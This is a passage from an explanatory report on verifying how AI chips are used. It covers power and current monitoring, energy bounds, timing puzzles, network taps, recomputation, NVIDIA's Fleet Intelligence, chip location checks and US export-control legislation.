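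- When idling was missing altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the verifier can tell that something is wrong.
- When the idle recording helped to set the threshold but was missing from the model, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have thought it was working.

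Training that gets into the recordings, by accident or by design, causes silent failure too, so inspectors would need to witness the recordings. They would also need recordings from several days, because a model based on about four minutes from one day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. Inspectors could then test the monitor by running training themselves. In the silent case above, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of such a test, which would have exposed the fault. Kimpson warns that passing this test isn't enough, because some hidden work resembles declared work more closely than ordinary training does.

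An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The check also flagged work unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, and a training run that discarded every update. This makes it suitable for checking a usage log, because the log itself can serve as the declaration. If the log records that a chip was answering customers at noon, but the current doesn't match that work, the verifier can ask what that chip was doing at that time. The approach suits a company that serves a few finished models for months. A research cluster that runs new code every day would need new recordings every day, and Kimpson did not test how well the check works with a long list of declared workloads.

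Kimpson also tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp, using the same model of GPU. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed the hidden run that looked most like declared work. A verifier would have to test either classifier on the operator's workloads before relying on it.

### A meter for the whole facility

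Putting probes on every power cable in a data centre with 100,000 chips would take a lot of equipment. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter on the building's supply could replace the probes. They used simulated power data because companies keep measurements at this scale private.

In Kimpson and colleagues' model, all the chips in a training run calculate together at high power and then exchange gradients at lower power, about once a second. This produces a regular pulse, but it drifts as machines slow down or warm up, so a test for a fixed frequency soon loses it. The team tracked the pulse with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path through a series of noisy measurements. In five-minute recordings, this detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs against a background of inference and smaller jobs,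 with false alarms in 1% of recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

They then tested eight ways of disguising the pulse. Only one hid training in a large share of the recordings, up to 73% in its strongest form. Over a full day, the tracker still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, and it raised false alarms on about 0.1% of days without a large training run. The disguise didn't slow the chips down, but it made learning less efficient. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, getting the same result took 93% more compute. Nobody knows whether the penalty is similar for a frontier model.

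Real training steps also vary in length. At the 15 steps per minute that Zhou and colleagues assumed for Tencent's tracer, the pulse would come every four seconds, slightly slower than any in the simulation. The verifier could search for slower pulses by analysing longer stretches of data. Large batteries that smooth a data centre's load for the electricity grid would be a bigger obstacle, because the meter would have to be between the batteries and the chips.

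A pulse doesn't prove that training is under way, because processing a large batch of documents or a chip's own power management can also produce one. The meter would also be of limited help in the opening example if the operator had declared a training run, since the verifier would then expect a pulse. The verifier could compare the pulse's rhythm with the steps in the log, or look for a second pulse that the log doesn't explain. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the pulse doesn't show how large a run is.

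Readings from outside the facility show still less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. A utility company would notice that load, but many industrial sites use as much power, so the load does not identify the building as an AI data centre.

### Why power reveals the kind of work better than the amount

The studies above concern the kind of work a chip is doing, but a compute threshold concerns the amount. Although every operation uses energy, Kimpson and colleagues calculated in their A100 study that an energy reading would fail to rule out hidden computation exceeding the chip's entire declared capacity.

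The reason is that the energy per operation isn't fixed. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. An 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51. The chip's background power also varied, within a band of 41 watts. A verifier who sees only the total has to allow for the most expensive honest explanation:

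hidden operations ≤ ((e_high − e_low) × C + E) ÷ e_hidden

Here C is the number of declared operations, e_high and e_low are the most and least energy each could have used, E is the uncertainty in background energy, and e_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

If an A100's log shows it running at 40% of its peak, the declared work is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. The power drawn by that work can vary by 136 watts, and the background adds another 41. Those 177 watts could power 3.5 × 10^14 hidden 8-bit operations per second, or 1.11 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The chip's free time alone limits hidden 8-bit work to 1.20 times that capacity, so the energy reading barely helps. It doesn't help at all if the hidden work is 16-bit, because the energy limit is about 0.75 times capacity and the free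 time already limits the work to 0.60 times.

The worst case over all levels of declared work is 1.16. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that declared work, background and hidden work can all take their most favourable values at once. To test what was possible in practice, the team prepared pairs of runs with the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The most hidden work in any pair was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. For the 1,000 H100s in the opening example, that would be 3.5 × 10^22 operations a day, about as much as the log contains.

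The limit falls as the verifier learns more:

| What the verifier knows, each row adding to the one above | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy used by the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two measured transformer layers | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

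The third row makes such a difference because the operations that used the least energy in the first two were multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. Real 8-bit transformer layers used about five times as much energy per operation. But the third row assumes that the operator wants useful results, which no instrument can confirm. The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, since faster clocks need higher voltage and more energy. Kimpson and colleagues say nobody can yet determine the clock speed reliably from outside. Without it, running the work again lowers the limit only to about 1.

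Kimpson caught almost all hidden work, while power draw constrains it only weakly in the A100 study, because the two used different features of the power draw and allowed different disguises. Kimpson used the shape of the current from one millisecond to the next, which differs between training and inference even when the total energy is the same. The A100 study used only the total energy. Kimpson tested five kinds of disguise, none of them tuned to the detector, whereas the A100 study allowed any combination of values observed on the hardware.

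The two methods also have different weaknesses. If an operator declares a million answers to customers but produces two million, the work is still of the declared kind, so the current would look right. The verifier would need to measure the amount of work to notice the difference. The energy bound strictly limits that amount, but it was calculated for a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues have no version yet for a facility in which thousands of chips share power and cooling.

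### Puzzles that test how busy a chip is

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* starts from the assumption that neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A chip that is busy with something else should answer late. The paper tries four kinds:

- **Search.** The chip looks for an input whose hash falls below a target. Thousands of threads can search at once, so this loads the whole chip. Solving times are random, so the verifier needs many puzzles before the average means anything.
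- **Repeated squaring.** The chip squares a large number over and over. Each step needs the previous result, so extra cores can't speed it up and the timing is much steadier.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The chip multiplies two matrices that the verifier has chosen, which occupies the tensor cores.
- **Memory.** The verifier first fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, it asks for a hash that depends on scattered pieces of that data.

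The memory puzzle relies on the GPU's own memory being much faster than anything outside it. At the H100 speeds given earlier, reading 12 GB takes 4 milliseconds from the GPU's memory and 94 milliseconds over the link towards the network. A late answer would suggest that the operator had moved the data out to make room for something else.

In tests on a T4, an older and smaller NVIDIA chip, running a language model on the same GPU slowed the search puzzle, and a larger model slowed it more. The verifier could therefore tell that something else was using the chip, but not what it was. The paper describes these signals as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs".

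Such puzzles would be most useful for the hours when the log records a chip as idle, because an honest operator would then have no reason to answer late. While declared work is running, the verifier would have to know how much that work slows the puzzles down. The puzzles also take up the operator's chip time, and the ones that run continuously use a lot of power. The memory puzzle needs to run only occasionally, so it is the easiest to keep up for months.

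### Traffic between machines

Training across many machines also produces a pattern in network traffic. If the operator trains several copies of the 64-billion-weight model from the earlier example on different data, the copies have to combine their gradients at every step. In a 16-bit format, each copy's gradients take up 128 GB, so with a step every four seconds, each copy has to send at least 32 GB per second. Copies that serve customers don't exchange gradients. One that generates 10,000 tokens per second sends about 40 KB of text per second, almost a million times less.

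A network tap could measure this without reading the contents, so it would also work on encrypted traffic. The tap has to be inside the facility because, as *How to Catch a GPU* notes, gradient traffic stays on the internal network, and outside connections carry only modest, irregular transfers such as datasets and saved models.

Traffic is also easier to reconcile with a log than arithmetic is. A hook in NCCL records the size of every message it handles, and those sizes should add up to roughly the number of bytes on the cable. The verifier has to allow for addressing, repeated packets and storage traffic, but this allowance is much smaller than the 60% gap between logged FLOPs and peak speed. The tap also picks up transfers that a GPU kernel starts itself, which the hook misses. The verifier could also see which machines exchange data, and so how many chips are working on the same run,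 which neither a power meter nor a FLOP counter shows.

A tap on the cables between racks doesn't cover NVLink traffic within a rack. Inference on a model too large for one machine also produces heavy traffic, and some training methods designed for slow connections exchange far less data than in this example. None of the studies discussed here tests how well a tap would distinguish these cases in a working cluster, so the contrast in the example still needs to be tested by experiment.

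### Recomputing samples of declared work

A verifier can also repeat some of the work in the log. The operator keeps the inputs and saved weights for each step, the verifier picks a few steps at random, and a trusted machine reruns them. If the results agree, the declared work happened and its FLOP count is right.

This is a strong test only if honest results agree exactly, which floating-point arithmetic makes difficult. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Between 2,048 and 4,096, one 16-bit format can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and so does adding another 1. If the computer adds the two 1s first, the answer is 2,050. Each entry in a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and different GPU kernels add them in different orders.

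The rounding differences are predictable, however. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* cites two studies, by Clifford and colleagues and by Schlögl and colleagues, which found that the differences are stable on a given GPU model and vary between models. They depend on which kernel cuBLAS or cuDNN selects, the order in which that kernel adds numbers, and whether it rounds between multiplying and adding. The shape of the batch can change which kernel the library selects, so the same prompt may produce slightly different numbers when the server processes it alongside different requests.

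A verifier who wants an exact match therefore needs the same GPU model, library version and batch. A hook in cuBLAS could record most of this, along with which kernel the library chose. The verifier could then also use the log to repeat the work.

For inference, the goal is bit-exact verification without a loss of performance (*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). Training is harder because the chips also have to add up gradients from many machines in a fixed order. Repeatability accounts for most of the overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for their scheme.

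If the results match exactly, the operator could publish a short hash of each one in advance, and the verifier would detect even a single wrong bit. If they agree only approximately, the verifier has to set a tolerance, and a tolerance wide enough for legitimate rounding differences might also accept a lower-precision calculation that uses less compute.

The verifier can check a single multiplication without repeating it. Freivalds' algorithm, which the timing study uses for its matrix puzzles, tests whether C is the product of A and B by choosing a random vector x and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, one round takes about 4 × 10^8 operations, compared with 1.1 × 10^12 for the full product. If the vectors consist of random zeros and ones, a wrong product passes each round at most half the time, so it passes all five of the study's rounds at most about 3% of the time. The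 comparison again needs a small tolerance for rounding.

Recomputation can replace a guess about efficiency with a measurement, though it can't rule out other work. Suppose the log in the opening example shows a training step every 4.4 seconds, and the same step takes 4.0 seconds when inspectors supervise a repeat on the same 1,000 chips. The declared work then accounts for all but 9% of the day. At peak BF16 speed, the chips could perform 7.8 × 10^21 operations in the remaining time, compared with 5.1 × 10^22 when the verifier knew only the log and the peak speed.

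This limit covers only work that slowed the declared steps. Chips also wait during a step, and other work could use some of that time without slowing the step. Kimpson's recordings included such a case, in which training ran alongside declared inference and used its spare capacity. The current probe flagged every window of the training, so a probe and a timed repeat would each detect some work that the other misses. So far, the evidence for the probe comes from one small model on one GPU.

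## Who controls the software, and what is deployed today?

How much independent checking a log needs depends on who could have altered it. A company that fine-tunes a model through someone else's website can't replace the provider's libraries, while a state with its own data centres can replace almost everything.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can replace the library | What a hook in it achieves |
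|---|---|---|
| Managed training service | The provider | Informs |
| Rented machines | Usually the customer | Informs about ordinary customers, fails against a determined one |
| A company's own data centre | The company | Deters, if staff would report tampering |
| A state under a treaty | The state | Fails on its own |

In a managed training service, the customer uploads data and chooses a few settings, and the provider's software runs the training. The customer can't edit the log, but the provider hardly needs one, because it can calculate the compute from the size of the model and the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 64 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^20 operations, and a log would mainly confirm that figure. The log is also good evidence only about customers, because a provider that trains its own models on the same machines could edit the record of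 its own work.

A customer who rents machines usually brings a container, a packaged program with its own copies of PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries. The provider could offer containers in which cuBLAS has a hook that logs calls, and many customers would use them for convenience. A customer with something to hide would use a copy without the hook. The provider couldn't infer much from missing log entries, because plenty of innocent code doesn't call cuBLAS.

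Heim and colleagues would instead rely on the customer's identity and the billing and technical records that providers already keep. With these, a provider could rule out any customer with fewer than about 6,500 H100s over 90 days, because a smaller cluster couldn't reach 10^26 operations in that time, even in FP8 at peak speed. Someone who rented smaller clusters from several providers would go undetected unless the providers or a regulator compared records.

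When a company trains models in its own data centre, those records no longer come from a third party. A law could require the company to run a hooked library and report the totals. Its engineers could replace the library, but several people would probably know, and any of them could tell the regulator. The company would also have to explain its spending on chips and electricity. A company that wants to look compliant, like Shavit's covert adversary, might decide the risk was too great. The deterrent comes mostly from penalties and whistleblower protection, and much less from the code.

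A state can order its engineers to rewrite the library and imprison anyone who reveals the change. Baker and colleagues would rely on six largely independent approaches, since any one might fail. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers acknowledge that many of the technologies don't exist yet or lack serious testing. A library log could still serve as the state's declaration of what its chips did, which would then be checked using these approaches.

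### What Fleet Intelligence reads

NVIDIA already has monitoring software on a large number of chips, though the company did not design it to attest to usage. In December 2025, NVIDIA presented the software, later named Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service that customers install themselves. It became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. An agent, a small program on the host, reads the state of the machine and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. Customers can then check their whole fleet on a dashboard for overheating, failing memory or idle chips. The agent's source code is public, and NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only.

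NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects:

| Kind of data | Examples | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | GPU serial number and unique ID, host name, public IP address | Inventory of chips |
| Configuration | Driver, CUDA and firmware versions | Checking for known software |
| Health | Temperatures, memory errors, faults in the links between GPUs | Explaining why a chip stopped |
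| Activity | Share of time the tensor cores are busy, power, energy, bytes sent over NVLink | Estimating how much work a chip did |

The list contains no GPU kernels, library calls, matrix sizes or jobs.

A verifier could use the activity readings to roughly estimate compute and compare the estimate with a library log. But like the hardware counters discussed earlier, the readings don't show whether the compute went to a training run or a busy chatbot.

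Attestation covers only the GPU's firmware and configuration, so it doesn't show what the chip has computed. NVIDIA's server returns a pass or a fail, once a day or on demand. Attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper chips such as the H100 can run the agent, but the service doesn't attest them.

NVIDIA's descriptions of the service do not mention that the GPU signs its activity readings, which pass through a host that the customer runs before they reach NVIDIA. A customer who wanted to understate its usage could therefore change the readings on that host.

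Customers can also request an inventory report signed by NVIDIA, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. The signature shows that the report came from NVIDIA but can't show that the readings were true when NVIDIA received them. In version 1.9, NVIDIA renamed the "integrity check" in its programming interface to "verification check", which the notes list as a change of name only.

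The service records when each machine last reported and charts the share of machines online over the past ten days. Customers can have it remove machines that stay offline, but those machines still appear in inventory reports, and the service keeps a record of the removals. A verifier who has to account for every chip-hour would therefore be able to see a gap in reporting, but might not be able to tell what caused it.

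### Location and identity are not usage

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas customers to use Fleet Intelligence. IANS reported that the requirement applies to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. They will have to show which chips they have, and where, in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that NVIDIA will visit sites after delivery, and that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, NVIDIA runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud.

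TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise customers who don't comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) found no start date and no explanation of how the audits will check a chip's location.

One possible method measures delays. TRT World reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general method:

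1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, this gives a maximum distance.

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly, because light needs about 25 milliseconds for the round trip of some 7,500 km. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, since network congestion can also delay replies.

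The locations on the Fleet Intelligence dashboard depend on what the customer enters. NVIDIA's *Inventory* tells customers to supply a "compute zone" when they install the agent, and its *Grouping and Tagging* says they can edit the zone's GPS coordinates. This is convenient for a company managing its own machines, but an auditor would need a delay measurement or a visit to confirm where the machines are.

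A chip can pass all these checks while doing work that a rule forbids. Even if every GPU at a data centre in Malaysia is genuine and in the right building, a developer in another country could rent those GPUs over the internet and train a model on them. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, raised this problem at a hearing on 3 December 2026, citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

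The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes it as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters that could train advanced models. To apply such a rule, a provider mainly has to know who its customers are and how many chips each can use together, which its own records should show. Usage attestation would be necessary if the rule depended on what customers did with the chips, for instance by allowing inference but limiting training.

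### The mining limiter

Fleet Intelligence isn't designed to recognise workloads, but NVIDIA has tried to do so before. In 2021 it put a limiter in some gaming cards to detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. By mid-2022, miners were running those cards at full speed again.

The limiter is partly comparable to a library hook. The buyers owned the cards, controlled the host and could make money by removing the limit, and once a few people had succeeded, everyone else could use the same software. But the limiter had support from signed firmware, which a hook in cuBLAS lacks.

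But the limiter had a harder task than a log does. It had to detect mining as it happened, and miners could tell from the card's speed whether it had. A log can record everything for later classification, and the operator need not see the result. Miners were also mostly anonymous buyers who broke no law by mining at full speed, whereas a company with 10,000 data-centre chips has a known address and contracts to lose. The episode is therefore good evidence against relying on software to slow down forbidden work on hardware that someone else controls. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would falsify a log if it could lose its supply of chips when caught.

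### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

US legislation is also mostly about location. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to reduce chip smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and it can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an operator could prepare for an audit.

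The quoted definition would let the department choose a software agent like Fleet Intelligence, but the purpose is to find diverted chips, which a mechanism could do without recording any operations.

By November, the Senate had included the act and two related measures in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese AI firms. The other, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers without endorsing them.

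Scott gave the last approval needed from congressional leaders on 3 December, so the final bill should contain all three. Eastland reported the next day that leaders expected to release the text within days and that Congress still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

Shortly after giving his approval, Scott opened the hearing with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He now conceded that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly allowed it. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply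 fully' with US policy* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he also told senators NVIDIA had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted all its chips, since some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Even an accurate count shows only where the chips were that day. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that NVIDIA's general counsel put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, which Huang said came after obstacles to inspecting some shipments. NVIDIA could also refuse to sell to a customer that would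 not run monitoring software, but this would put pressure on the customer only if it still wanted new chips.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae, which relays his comments to MIT Technology Review. Each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. The Chip Security Act would help the government find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster's plan is closer than the act is to the firmware licences that Petrie proposed.

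### Political and commercial objections

The chip industry's main technical objection has been that tracking may not work. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, called the requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a feasibility study before it legislated. In March 2026, the association, to which NVIDIA belongs, described them as untested and possibly infeasible.

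This objection now looks weak for location. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but they put nothing in writing and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account. The company has since announced that it will require a tracking tool itself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that delay measurements would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. The objection would be stronger against a requirement to report usage, since no product on the market produces a complete, signed record of what a chip has computed.

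NVIDIA has also argued that built-in controls make chips less secure. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's view that chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. This argument applies to licences that can shut a chip down, but much less to a program that only reads data. As Transformer points out, neither delay measurements nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor.

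That distinction may not reassure foreign customers. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether tracking features could give the United States access to secure systems, which the company denies. Even a harmless agent sends information to an American company, and under the new requirement the results will support audits by an American agency. A usage log would reveal more than Fleet Intelligence does, including the dimensions of customers' models.

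NVIDIA worries that such distrust would cost it sales, and Transformer also reports a concern that mandatory tracking could make Huawei's chips more attractive abroad. A hook in NVIDIA's software would not reach customers who switched to those chips.
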